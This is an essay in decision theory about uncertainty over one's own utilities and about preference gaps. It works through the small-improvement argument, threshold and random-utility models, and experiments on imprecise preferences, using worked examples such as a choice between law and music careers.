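Paul could also have reached his answer by averaging. Pressing the button is worse than leaving it alone under each candidate utility function, so it is worse on average, whatever common scale we use. Averaging also gives the same answer as the self-confident rule whenever that rule ranks one act best for every candidate. Reasoning by cases therefore gives the rule an advantage over ordinary causal decision theory, but not over averaging.

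### Susan's cigarette

The second problem concerns evidential decision theory. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She thinks smokers get lung cancer more often only because a certain condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She prefers smoking to not smoking whether or not she will get cancer. Smoking may still be bad news, because it suggests that she has the condition.

Isaacs and Levinstein suppose that someone offers an agent a Camel. She knows that she would rather smoke any cigarette than none, but not whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. Accepting would be evidence that she prefers Camels, and refusing would be evidence that she prefers Marlboros. She is convinced that one of these preferences is correlated with the condition, but she doesn't know which one she believes it is. In fact, she prefers Camels and believes that Camel-lovers are at greater risk.

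Suppose that smoking is worth 1 and cancer −20, and that the risk of cancer is 20 per cent with the dangerous preference and 10 per cent with the other. If Susan smokes the Camel, she will be 80 per cent confident that she prefers Camels. If she refuses it, she will be 20 per cent confident of that. Ordinary evidential decision theory then gives these values:

| What she believes | Smoke | Refuse |
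|---|---|---|
| Camel-lovers are at greater risk | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Marlboro-lovers are at greater risk | −1.4 | −3.6 |

She should refuse in the first case and smoke in the second, and since she doesn't know which belief is hers, she can't tell what to do. Under the self-confident version, we hold her brand preference fixed, so her risk of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking is therefore better by 1 in all four combinations of preference and belief, and she can work this out without knowing which combination is hers.

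The reasoning resembles the "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory, an older argument by Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells that Huttegger describes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Roughly, a smoker who notices her urge to smoke already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more from lighting the cigarette. That defence requires her to know her own beliefs and desires, whereas the self-confident rule conditions on them whether or not she knows them.

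Neither approach works if the correlation bypasses the agent's beliefs and desires. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent in a prisoner's dilemma who may choose one act and accidentally perform the other, and whose tendency to slip is highly correlated with her opponent's. Knowing her beliefs and desires would not remove this correlation. Similarly, if Susan's condition sometimes made her take a cigarette after she had decided to refuse, smoking would still be evidence of cancer given her decision situation, and a self-confident evidentialist might have to refuse the cigarette.

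### Doubts that never affect a bet

Constructivists, who hold that credences and utilities summarize preferences, may deny that a self-confident agent can be uncertain about her own utilities. By the usual method of inferring credences from preferences, someone who will bet on a proposition at any odds is certain of it. The buyer who risks her life for a nickel would therefore count as certain that she has u_B, so she could not also be 90 per cent confident that she has u_A.

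Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this takes for granted the usual way of reading credences, which their theory challenges. They also point out that the disagreement affects what agents choose as well as how their choices are described. An ordinary agent may accept a bet on her own utilities at good odds and refuse it at bad ones, but a self-confident agent must accept it at any odds if she will win and refuse it at any odds if she will lose. And even if credences and utilities are only representations, which acts she can perform is still a plain fact, so a constructivist can at least accept that the rule conditions on those acts.

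Isaacs and Levinstein answer formally with a representation theorem adapted from one that James Joyce published in 1999. Joyce describes an agent by two rankings of propositions, one by how much she wants them to be true and one by how likely she thinks they are. He includes the second because, on his axioms, preferences alone don't determine a unique set of credences. Isaacs and Levinstein give the agent a pair of rankings in each possible world. Her likelihood ranking must give her actual decision situation some chance of being the one she is in, but it may give other situations some chance too. Her preference ranking must treat everything incompatible with her actual situation as if it had no chance of being true. The two rankings have to fit each other only once we set aside the worlds outside that situation.

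An agent who meets these and Joyce's other conditions has a unique credence function P and, once we fix a unit and a zero point, a unique utility function u. She prefers one proposition X to another exactly when its conditional expected utility is higher:

V(X) = Σ P(o | X, d)·u(o),

where o runs over the outcomes and d is her actual decision situation. So there is a consistent description of someone who doubts that she has u_B and still bets on it at any odds.

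Whether this satisfies a constructivist depends on what she accepts as data. A buyer who was certain of u_B would have the same preferences as the uncertain buyer, and only the likelihood ranking distinguishes them. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that "austere constructivists" may object to using that ranking, though Joyce had independent reasons for it. Someone who accepts only preferences as data can still insist that the buyer is certain of u_B and wrong about her own confidence. The theorem also doesn't provide a common scale across decision situations, because it fixes the unit and zero point separately in each one.

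### What does buying an apple reveal?

If the buyer picks the apple, she might reasonably take this as evidence that she prefers apples. That raises the worry that she could make any choice look good just by making it. Suppose she thinks she always acts on her actual utilities, and she calculates the mean utility of each fruit assuming she buys it. In Houlding's figures, an apple is worth 1 on both candidate utility functions, while a banana is worth 0 on u_A and 2 on u_B. If she buys the banana, she must have u_B, so the banana is worth 2. By this calculation, she should buy the banana even if she began 99 per cent confident of u_A.

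Her mistake is to assume that her choice depends on her actual utility function. She chose by a calculation that would have come out the same way if she had u_A. By Bayes' rule, her credence in u_A after buying fruit f should be

P(u_A | f) = P(f | u_A)·P(u_A) / [P(f | u_A)·P(u_A) + P(f | u_B)·P(u_B)].

An agent who maximizes the mean is equally likely to buy f whether she has u_A or u_B, as long as her credences are the same in both cases. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and P(u_A | f) = P(u_A). If she knows her credences and that she chooses this way, she learns nothing about θ from her choice. If she is 90 per cent confident in u_A, the banana is worth only 0.2, and she should buy the apple.

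A shopkeeper who doesn't know a customer's credences about her own tastes may still learn about those tastes from what she buys. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who prefer apples are confident enough of it to buy one, and that only 30 per cent of people who prefer bananas buy an apple. If the shopkeeper initially thought the two preferences equally likely, he should become 70 per cent confident that she prefers apples when she buys one. Her purchase is evidence of her credences, which are evidence of her tastes. If she doesn't know her own credences either, she can draw the same conclusion from her purchase.

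An agent who acts on her actual utilities gives much better evidence. If she never slips, buying an apple proves that she has u_A. Suppose she buys the fruit she really prefers 90 per cent of the time. If she was 90 per cent confident of u_A and then finds herself buying a banana, her credence in u_A should drop to

0.1·0.9 / (0.1·0.9 + 0.9·0.1) = 0.5.

The dieter can learn about her desire from the cookie in this way. But she already had that desire, and refusing the cookie just to get better news about herself would not have weakened it.

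Susan's case relies on the same kind of inference, and she may not be entitled to it. She is choosing between a Camel and nothing, and would rather smoke either brand than go without. If she acted on that preference, she would take the Camel whichever brand she liked better, so taking it would be no evidence of which one she prefers. A committed follower of self-confident evidential decision theory would also smoke in every case. The inference makes more sense if Susan is unsure whether she will follow any theory, and thinks that a taste for Marlboros would make her more inclined to refuse the Camel.

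Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees with Wolfgang Spohn that assigning probabilities to one's own options is of no use while one is still deciding between them. The buyer could accept this and still learn from past choices, since the probability that she bought a banana yesterday isn't a probability for any of today's options. Peterson, in *Indeterminate preferences*, gives predictions of one's own choices a larger role. He doubts that people always know their preferences and are disposed to act on them, and he uses the probabilities an agent assigns to her own choices to describe preferences that are not determinate. For example, a buyer who expects to take the apple about half the time might have a definite preference but often choose against it by mistake, or she might be wrong about what she prefers. She might also have a preference gap, in which case taking the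 apple today is no evidence for u_A over u_B.

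## Why does a small improvement often fail to settle a choice?

A preference gap is easier to recognise in an important choice. Suppose a woman has job offers from a law firm and an orchestra. She knows a good deal about both careers but has no settled preference between them. The law firm then raises its offer by $100 a year. She prefers the law job with the extra $100 to the same job without it, but she is as undecided between law and music as before. The extra $100 wouldn't have settled her choice if the orchestra had offered it instead. We will call this practical insensitivity.

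Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, calls such a person ambivalent. Someone who was merely indifferent between the jobs would take whichever came with the extra $100. Ambivalence, in Doody's sense, is a state of the person's desires. She may also believe that neither career is objectively better, but that belief is separate from her ambivalence.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have used cases like this to argue that a rational person's preferences can be incomplete. If L is the law job, M is the music job and L⁺ is the law job with the extra $100, the premises are:

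1. She does not prefer L to M, or M to L.
2. She prefers L⁺ to L.
3. She does not prefer L⁺ to M.
4. If she were indifferent between L and M and preferred L⁺ to L, she would prefer L⁺ to M.

The first three premises describe her, and the last follows from transitivity. If she were indifferent between law and music, the extra $100 would make her prefer law. It doesn't, so she isn't indifferent. Since she doesn't prefer either job, she has a preference gap.

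According to Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Ronald de Sousa first presented the small improvement argument in 1974, though Savage had already considered slightly improving one of two options between which someone seems indifferent. De Sousa's example is a woman who seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and receiving $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. De Sousa concluded that she finds virtue and money incomparable. In the 1980s Joseph Raz used a similar argument about which of two options is better, rather than which one somebody prefers.

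Ruth Chang's *Introduction* (1997) to a book on incommensurable values adapts Raz's example of a choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, where the improvement is ten dollars. Chang considers this the most powerful argument for incomparability, but she does not think it succeeds. Suppose two philosophers are almost identical, except that one is slightly more proficient technically and the other writes slightly more clearly. Improving one of them slightly may not make that one the better philosopher, yet it is hard to believe that two people so alike can't be compared. Chang concludes that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

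### One number for each option

No precise representation fits the woman with the two job offers. Suppose one did, and let V(X) be the number it gives to option X, so that she prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. She has no preference between law and music, so V(L) = V(M). She prefers the law job with the extra $100 to the law job without it, so V(L⁺) > V(L). Any improvement to one of two tied options breaks the tie, however small it is, so V(L⁺) > V(M). She would then prefer the improved law job to the music job, but we said that she doesn't.

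The proof holds whether V is a single utility function, the mean of several candidates, or the conditional expected utility that the self-confident rule uses. So being unsure of her utility function can't make her practically insensitive, as long as she ends up with one number for each job.

To see this in an example, suppose that she has two candidate utility functions, u₁ and u₂, which she thinks equally likely, and that their units are comparable:

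| | Law | Music | Law, improved by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| u₂ | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |

Law is 4 units better on u₁ and music is 5 units better on u₂, but on the mean utility function she has a definite preference for music, by 7.5 to 7. If the law job becomes one unit better on both u₁ and u₂, she prefers law, by 8 to 7.5, although law still ranks higher only on u₁ and music only on u₂.

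One unit is probably worth much more than $100 a year. If $100 is worth 0.01 units, it raises the mean utility of law only to 7.01, and she should still choose music. Her choice was already settled before the $100, though an observer might say the $100 had failed to settle it. The two options tie only if her confidence in u₁ is 5/9, or about 55.56 per cent, and then the $100 would break the tie. It changes what she should choose only if her confidence is between about 55.44 and 55.56 per cent. So averaging can explain why a small improvement seldom changes anyone's choice, but not how she could have no preference both before and after the improvement.

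She could have none if she had no definite common scale. Suppose a unit on u₂ counts for k times as much as a unit on u₁. With equal probabilities, law has the higher mean if k is below 0.8, and music does if k is above 0.8. The extra $100 raises that threshold only to about 0.804. If, like the fruit buyer, she can only place k within a range, say from 0.5 to 2, she can't use averaging to choose between the jobs, with or without the $100. But then she has a range of means for each job, and the representation is no longer precise. If she put probabilities on the values of k, she could average over them and get one number for each job again.

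### A ranking she does not know

Perhaps she has a complete ranking of the jobs but can't tell what it is. The philosopher Donald Regan raised an objection of this kind against Raz. In Regan's view, careers this different are so hard to compare that we are never justified in judging that neither is better. We can only say that we are uncertain.

Chang replies that people sometimes have good evidence that neither option is better. In her example, a committee must appoint either a metaphysician or a moral philosopher. Its members read the candidates' work, consult experts, deliberate at length and conclude that neither is the more talented philosopher. Chang thinks their care gives this judgement at least some warrant. Such care does rule out a large and obvious difference between the candidates. But a careful committee would also fail to find a winner if one candidate were slightly better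 in a way that is very hard to detect, so its failure is only weak evidence against such a difference.

A hidden ranking would help explain why a small raise doesn't settle the choice for the woman with the two job offers. Suppose she measures law's advantage over music in dollars of salary, and thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from −$20,000 to $20,000 a year. She is therefore 50 per cent confident that law is better. If the law firm adds $100 a year to its offer, her confidence rises to 50.25 per cent. That hardly seems enough for her to declare law the better career, so it makes sense for her to hesitate, keep thinking, and refuse to say which job she prefers.

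The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that those who believe in a hidden ranking can treat her as averaging over the rankings she may have. The raise increases the expected advantage of the law job from zero to $100, so she should take it, even though she has almost no idea whether it is the better job.

People reason this way easily when they are ignorant of something else. Suppose one of two sealed envelopes contains $20,000, the other is empty, and she may take one. If someone clips a $100 note to the left envelope, she will take that one. She is no more confident than before that it holds the $20,000, but she knows which one to choose. If the careers were like the envelopes, the extra $100 should settle her choice just as easily. Her ignorance explains why she won't say which career is better, but not why the $100 leaves her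 undecided about which job to take.

A defender of the hidden ranking can answer that exact ties are rare. Perhaps the mean utility of music is already higher, as it was in the table, and she hasn't noticed. The $100 then makes no difference because she already has a preference. This reply is reasonable, but it implies she is mistaken when she says she has no settled preference, so she isn't practically insensitive.

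### What would she do if she acted on hidden utilities?

Her choices might provide some evidence. Suppose her actual utility function ranks music above law by the equivalent of $3,000 a year. She doesn't know this, but she acts on it anyway, as the dieter acts on her desire for the cookie. She may agonise over the decision, but she will choose music. She will also turn down the law job with an extra $100, or even $2,900. Once the raise passes $3,000 she will switch to law, perhaps without being able to say why.

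All of these choices fit a single ranking. As long as her utilities stay the same and she makes no mistakes, she will never choose law over music on one occasion and music over the improved law job on another. Those choices would require V(L) ≥ V(M) and V(M) ≥ V(L⁺), which together imply V(L) ≥ V(L⁺), but she prefers the law job with the extra $100. Someone with a preference gap might well make both choices, because that person has no preference between law and music that would rule out either one.

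Few people choose a career often enough for us to find out, but we could look for the same pattern in smaller choices. If the fruit buyer takes the apple today, and tomorrow takes the banana even though apples have become 2p cheaper, her choices don't fit a fixed ranking. This doesn't prove that she has a preference gap, because her tastes may have changed overnight or she may have picked up the wrong fruit. The larger the improvement, the less plausible it is that she ignored it by mistake. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers versions of the argument with much larger improvements, which seem more promising than the original.

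### Is it vague which job she prefers?

Other critics think that people who say "neither is better" usually mean something weaker. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, compare it to saying that a man with thinning hair isn't bald, but isn't not bald either. That is literally a contradiction, so we take it to mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, the woman with the job offers may mean only that she doesn't definitely prefer law and doesn't definitely prefer music. If so, what she says is true and consistent with completeness. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, had already objected that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that comes with vague comparisons.

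Dorr and colleagues also argue directly that there are no gaps. Someone who likes broccoli and doesn't like chocolate must like broccoli more than chocolate. A long series of jobs, alternately in law and music, could gradually improve from jobs a person wouldn't like to jobs she would. If she liked one job but not its neighbour, she would like it more than its neighbour, so there would be no gap between them. If there were a gap between each job and the next, she would therefore have to like all of the jobs or none of them, which is false.

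Someone who believes in gaps could reply that the principle about broccoli and chocolate fails for options close to the boundary between what a person likes and what she doesn't. Dorr and colleagues find this reply hard to accept, because the inference seems obvious in every case. In *Consequences of comparability*, the same three philosophers conclude that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences.

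Even if they are right, it does not follow that one number for each job describes her adequately. If it is vague which job she prefers, there are many acceptable ways to make "prefers" precise. Each may yield a different complete ranking and utility function, and perhaps no fact about her desires singles out one of them.

Epistemicism holds that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. There is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but nobody can find out what it is. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, argue that if epistemicism is true and the hard cases are cases of vagueness, one option is always better than the other or they are exactly equal. They don't defend either assumption. Their view would explain why careful inquiry never settles such cases, which was Chang's reason for doubting that people are merely uncertain.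 But it also implies that the woman doesn't know her own ranking, like someone choosing between the sealed envelopes, so if the two jobs have the same mean utility, the $100 should still decide the matter.

### Completeness or transitivity?

Raleigh's criticism concerns the argument's last premise, transitivity. Instead of assuming it and concluding that her preferences are incomplete, we could assume that they are complete. Since she prefers neither law nor music, she must then be indifferent between them. But she prefers the improved law job to the original and doesn't prefer it to music, so her preferences violate transitivity. Both arguments use the same description of her, so Raleigh calls the small-improvement argument a red herring. It gives us no reason to give up completeness unless we already have a better reason to keep transitivity.

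On Doody's account, being indifferent between two options partly means that improving either one would settle the choice. So if adding $100 to one of two job offers doesn't settle someone's choice, she was never indifferent between them. This explains how to use the word "indifferent", but it leaves open whether someone could reasonably regard two jobs as equally good and still not care about $100.

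The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences might pay to exchange A for B, B for C, and C for A, and end up where she started with less money. But some philosophers reply that she could foresee this and refuse to trade. Raleigh adds that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they don't seem to help us choose between transitivity and completeness.

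Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter tried to make the argument without transitivity. They suppose that two options are equally good, then substitute one for the other in the premise that an improved version of the first isn't better than the second. It follows that the improved version isn't better than the original, which is absurd, so the two options can't be equally good. Raleigh points out that equally good options are still different options. Anyone who assumes that we can always swap them in comparisons has already assumed the last premise of the original argument.

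Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza claimed in 2010 that the small-improvement argument's two main premises conflict, so we shouldn't accept both. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of them avoids the conflict.

In a precise representation, every option has one number and she prefers whichever has the higher number, so her preferences must be both complete and transitive. The representation is therefore wrong about her whichever condition she violates. To defend it, we have to deny that she has the preferences described in the first three premises, or say that it would be irrational to have them. If we say only that they are irrational, the mean utility function might still determine what she should choose, but it wouldn't describe the preferences she has.

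Such preferences are also not obviously irrational. If she could choose among all three jobs, she could rule out the law job without the extra $100 and take either of the others, since there is no available job she prefers to either one. *Small amendment arguments* treats the small improvement as one of three changes that would support the same conclusion, and it also finds that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

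The condition she violates affects what we use instead of a single number. If she has a preference gap, we might describe her with a set of utility functions. If she is indifferent between law and music, and also between music and the improved law job, we might suppose that differences as small as $100 don't affect her when she compares such different careers. Messerli and Reuter asked people about such hard cases, and Raleigh reports that their results suggest a significant majority would violate transitivity.

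## Can limited sensitivity to small differences explain it?

The woman with the two job offers notices an extra $100 a year when she compares two versions of the law job, but the extra money doesn't help her choose between law and music. No single utility function could describe her if every difference in utility produced a preference, but one might if she responds only to differences that are large enough. Luce (1956) developed such a theory in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*.

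### A just noticeable difference

In the simplest version of the theory, an agent prefers x to y if and only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is a fixed positive threshold. If neither utility is higher than the other by more than δ, she is indifferent. Preferences with this structure form a semiorder.

Suppose we measure utility in dollars of salary, and the woman's threshold is 80. Law is worth 0, music 50, and law with the extra $100 is worth 100. She is indifferent between law and music, and between music and the improved law job, because each pair is 50 apart. But she prefers the improved law job to the original, because they are 100 apart. The small-improvement argument starts from these same judgements, and her indifference is not transitive.

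This kind of indifference is easy to understand when options differ in only one respect. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes a series of flats that differ only in their fixtures, which change slightly from one flat to the next, going from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful. Someone who wants a tasteful flat might be indifferent between any two consecutive flats and still prefer the last to the first. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, consider semiorders a more realistic model of consumers than ordinary utility theory, since people can't perceive very small differences.

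The job offers are harder to fit. If the law firm adds another $100, law is worth 200, which is 150 more than music, and she should now prefer law. Changing the numbers does not help. Call the job with both raises L⁺⁺, and suppose she notices each raise. Since she didn't prefer music to the original law job, u(M) is at most u(L) + δ. Therefore

u(L⁺⁺) > u(L⁺) + δ > u(L) + 2δ ≥ u(M) + δ,

and she prefers L⁺⁺ to music. On a threshold theory, two improvements that she can notice are always enough to settle the choice. Someone torn between two careers would hardly be won over by $200 a year.

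We could raise the threshold to $5,000, so that $200 would often leave her undecided. But she would then also be indifferent between the law job and the same job with $4,000 more, even though she can easily compare those two offers by reading the salaries. Luce let the threshold vary with the level of utility, but the same argument applies with small changes. It also applies to a model in *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), in which an agent can tell two options apart only if they are at least a certain number of places apart in her ranking. This is a semiorder with ranks in place of utilities. Oddly, a new job offer ranked between law and music might also create a preference between them in this model.

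Thoma also explains why people who find it hard to weigh different goods are not simply indifferent. Suppose someone can't choose between a small flat near the countryside and a medium-sized one near work. The building near work has flats of many sizes, and the largest is clearly better than the countryside flat. If she were indifferent between the first two, there would have to be an exact size at which a flat near work became preferable, and her desires may not determine one. Adding a threshold for sensitivity to differences would change that size but still require an exact one.

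### Choices that vary from day to day

Psychologists who study perception don't usually find a sharp threshold. They often define a just noticeable difference as the smallest increase that people detect 75 per cent of the time. In 1959 Luce published another theory of imperfect discrimination, in which utilities determine only how likely the agent is to choose each option. Horan, in *Threshold Luce Rules*, unifies the two theories. For a choice between two options, we can write the 1959 theory as

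P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/s)),

where a larger s means more variable choices. This is also an example of a random-utility model. Each time the agent chooses, chance raises or lowers the utility of each option, and she takes whichever is then higher.

Suppose law and music have the same utility, again measured in dollars, and s is 5,000. The woman then has a 50 per cent chance of choosing law. An extra $100 for law raises this only to 50.5 per cent, but an extra $10,000 raises it to 88 per cent. If she chose once without the extra $100 and once with it, there would be about a 25 per cent chance that she picked law the first time and music the second. No fixed ranking could produce that pair of choices without mistakes, but the pair might show only that her choices vary, not that she has a preference gap.

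The formula goes wrong when she compares the two versions of the law job. Their utilities also differ by 100, so it predicts that she will choose the higher salary only 50.5 per cent of the time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models that avoid this by dividing the difference in utility by a measure of how unlike the options are. If law and music are 5,000 apart on that measure and the two law jobs are 20 apart, the $100 raises the chance of choosing law over music to 50.5 per cent, as before. But she will choose the better-paid of the two law jobs 99.3 per cent of the time.

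These models still restrict people's choices. He and Natenzon prove that the only testable restriction is a form of transitivity for probabilities. Roughly, if someone chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, she must choose x over z at least as often as the less frequent of those two choices.

Such a model can describe the woman's choices well without explaining why she has no settled preference. If her utilities are fixed and her choices vary because of errors, each job still has a single utility, and she only has trouble acting on it. When law and music are equally good, the improved law job is better than music, so choosing music over it is a mistake. If the utilities themselves fluctuate, she may prefer law on Monday and music on Tuesday, but the model gives her no reason to go by one day's utilities rather than the other's.

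### An analyst who doesn't know her utility function

Decision analysts, who advise other people on their choices, know their clients' utility functions only roughly. They can handle this with sensitivity analysis, in which they assume that the client has one true utility function, vary their estimate of it over a plausible range, and check whether the best option changes.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, mention someone who can't choose between insurance policies because she is unsure how much risk she can tolerate. For a simpler example with numbers, suppose a client has £20,000 and a 10 per cent chance of a £10,000 medical bill. She can buy insurance that covers the whole bill. An analyst thinks her utility for £x is somewhere between √x, which would make her mildly risk-averse, and −1/x, which would make her much more risk-averse. He also tries log x,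 which is in between.

| Utility of £x | Sure sum as good as going uninsured | Insure for £1,000? | Insure for £1,300? | Insure for £2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | £18,846 | Yes | No | No |
| log x | £18,661 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −1/x | £18,182 | Yes | Yes | No |

If insurance costs £1,000, she is left with £19,000 for certain, which on all three functions is better than going uninsured. If it costs £2,000, she is left with £18,000, which is worse on all three. The analyst can advise her in both cases without finding out which function is hers.

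At £1,300 the method no longer gives a recommendation, so the analyst needs to know more about her attitude to risk. He could measure it as we measured Bangkok's utility, by asking what chance of £20,000, with £10,000 otherwise, would be as good to her as a sure £15,000. An answer of about 54 per cent would point to √x, in which case she should not insure, while about 67 per cent would point to −1/x, in which case she should.

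If she can't be that precise, the analyst can tell her how much each mistake would cost. Buying the insurance when her function is √x would be as bad as losing £146, and going without it when her function is −1/x would be as bad as losing £518. That may incline her to buy. But to weigh one mistake against the other, she would need probabilities for the utility functions or a rule that doesn't require them, and sensitivity analysis doesn't provide either.

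A £10 discount would leave the analysis inconclusive, since £18,710 is still between £18,661 and £18,846. It may be only the analyst who is undecided, even though this looks like practical insensitivity. If the client's function is log x, she should buy the insurance with or without the discount. The range of functions here represents what the analyst doesn't know about her, but a set of utility functions can also describe an agent whose own preferences are unsettled. If the woman with the two job offers has a preference gap, no function in an analyst's range is the true one, so asking her more questions won't identify one.

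### Asking people when they are unsure

Several experiments have let people say that they don't know what they prefer. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, showed 82 people gambles such as a 60 per cent chance of £35 and otherwise £17. Each gamble appeared next to a column of guaranteed amounts, rising in steps of 50p. For each amount, participants marked whether they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They also had to mark the point at which they would switch from the gamble to the money, and the researchers based their payment on these choices.

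Across the 33 gambles, an average of 87 per cent of people reported a range of amounts about which they were unsure. For the gamble above, the average range was £3.73 wide. Someone who is unsure about both £24 and £24.50 is practically insensitive to 50p, assuming she would rather have £24.50 than £24.

These ranges are much too wide for a simple threshold theory. If people notice a difference of 50p between two sums of money, then by the argument about the two raises they can be unsure about at most two amounts in a row, but a range of £3.73 includes about eight. The theory would also need very different thresholds at almost the same level of utility. Participants valued a gamble between £18 and £14 at about £16 on average, and were unsure over a range of £1. They valued a gamble between £30 and £6 at about £14, but were unsure over a range of £6.55. The results fit He and Natenzon's models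 better, since a gamble between £30 and £6 is less like a sure sum than one between £18 and £14.

Cubitt and colleagues also had people value 14 of the gambles twice, with other tasks in between. The ranges showed no general tendency to shrink or grow, so people weren't unsure just because the task was new. Valuations also changed more between the two occasions for gambles with wider ranges, and differences in average width accounted for 82 per cent of the differences in that variability. We would expect this if choices are partly random and people know it. But Cubitt and colleagues point out that people might instead say they are unsure because they lack good reasons to choose one way or the other. In that case, their choices would vary because they have no settled preference.

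*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) more strongly supports the idea that people have one best answer but only noisy access to it. Its online experiments involved more than 3,000 people. In one task, participants stated the value of a gamble and then said how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around that figure. They expressed some doubt in more than 80 per cent of these decisions. People with more doubt gave less consistent answers when they repeated a problem, and their valuations responded less to changes in the probability of winning. Doubt increased when the researchers wrote the probabilities as algebraic expressions, which make a gamble harder to evaluate without changing what anyone wants, so at least some of the doubt was about the calculation. However, the question presupposes that a true value exists, so people with a preference gap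 had no way to answer that there was none.

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers estimated each person's preferences using only the pairs that person had ranked, then used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. Participants therefore had no need to guess when they couldn't rank a pair.

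The results suggest that many people have preference gaps but seldom encounter them in simple choices. Of the participants, 39 per cent said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main reason, because when Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the probabilities, 37 per cent still said at least once that they didn't know. This suggests that people's attitudes to risk are unsettled, and expected utility theory treats those attitudes as part of the utility function.

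People also distinguished not knowing from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same, and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. If we plot each gamble's two payoffs as a point on a graph, the pairs people couldn't rank were further apart on average than the pairs they ranked the same (6.32 versus 4.72 for comparisons with one fixed gamble, and 9.20 versus 5.96 for comparisons with another). A threshold theory treats both answers as responses to a small difference in utility. It is compatible with these distances, since very different gambles can have nearly the same utility, but it doesn't explain why people gave two different answers.

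Participants also made the same comparisons, before or afterwards, without the option of saying that they didn't know or were indifferent. In 14 per cent of the cases where they stated a preference with all four answers available, they chose the other gamble when they had to pick one. These reversals were most common for the pairs that other people had been unable to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals come from preference gaps people aren't aware of, which would mean that 98 per cent of participants had gaps. They acknowledge that random variation could also explain them. On a random-utility model, people should reverse their choices most often when two gambles are closely matched for them, and those may well be the pairs that others find hard to rank. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) develops formal tests for the related problem of whether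 people's choices and valuations could reflect the same stable preferences once we allow for noise.

Two other experiments tried to rule out explanations that don't involve gaps in people's preferences. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people choose between a gamble with known odds and a bet on a ball drawn from an urn with unknown contents, or leave the choice to chance. About half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, in a pattern that neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference could explain. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Many choices fitted expected utility theory, but those that didn't were often incompatible even with very general models of complete preferences. However, everyone in that experiment wanted the same prize and was unsure only about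 the shapes, so it is evidence of imprecise beliefs, which people can have without an unsettled utility function.

Other studies favour models without gaps. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which 138 people chose consumer goods from 50 menus and could take more than one item from each. Most came close to maximizing a utility function and were indifferent between at least some of the goods. In another experiment, Bouacida found that ordinary complete and transitive preferences could account for 40 per cent of observed choices. Adding thresholds or gaps to the model did not raise that figure. However, complete preferences could account for 96 per cent if the model also let the way people chose depend on the menu.

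When people make many choices, those choices rarely fit any utility function exactly. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget between three assets. Only 20 of them were perfectly consistent with maximizing some utility function, and nobody was perfectly consistent with expected utility theory. If we overlook inconsistencies worth less than a tenth of the budget, 28.6 per cent were consistent with expected utility theory. Nearly everyone, then, failed to maximize a precise utility function without error, but errors, thresholds or gaps could each have produced the inconsistencies.

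All of these choices were simpler than a choice between careers. In another experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs behind symbols and wrote others as long sums. The share of people who said at least once that they didn't know rose to 76 per cent. Some of them may only have lacked information or disliked the arithmetic, whereas the woman with the two job offers knows a good deal about both careers and can easily add $100 to a salary.

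## How does a set of utility functions represent an unsettled preference?

The woman with the two job offers had two candidate utility functions. Law was worth 10 and music 6 on u₁, while law was worth 4 and music 9 on u₂. Averaging the two gave her a definite preference for music. Suppose instead that we keep both functions, put no probabilities on them, and apply the unanimity rule, so that she prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher. The functions rank law and music differently, so she prefers neither job to the other.

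If the law job becomes one unit better, it is worth 11 on u₁ and 5 on u₂. She prefers the improved job to the original, which is lower on both functions. But music is still higher on u₂, so she remains undecided between music and the improved law job. She has all the preferences that the small-improvement argument attributes to her, and they are transitive.

A large enough improvement settles the choice. Music leads by 5 units on u₂, so law has to improve by more than 5 units. If $100 a year is worth 0.01 units on both functions, law needs a raise of more than $50,000 a year. On a threshold theory, two noticeable raises are always enough to settle it. With a set of utility functions, she can prefer each law offer to the one before it, $100 at a time, and stay undecided about music through the first 500 raises.

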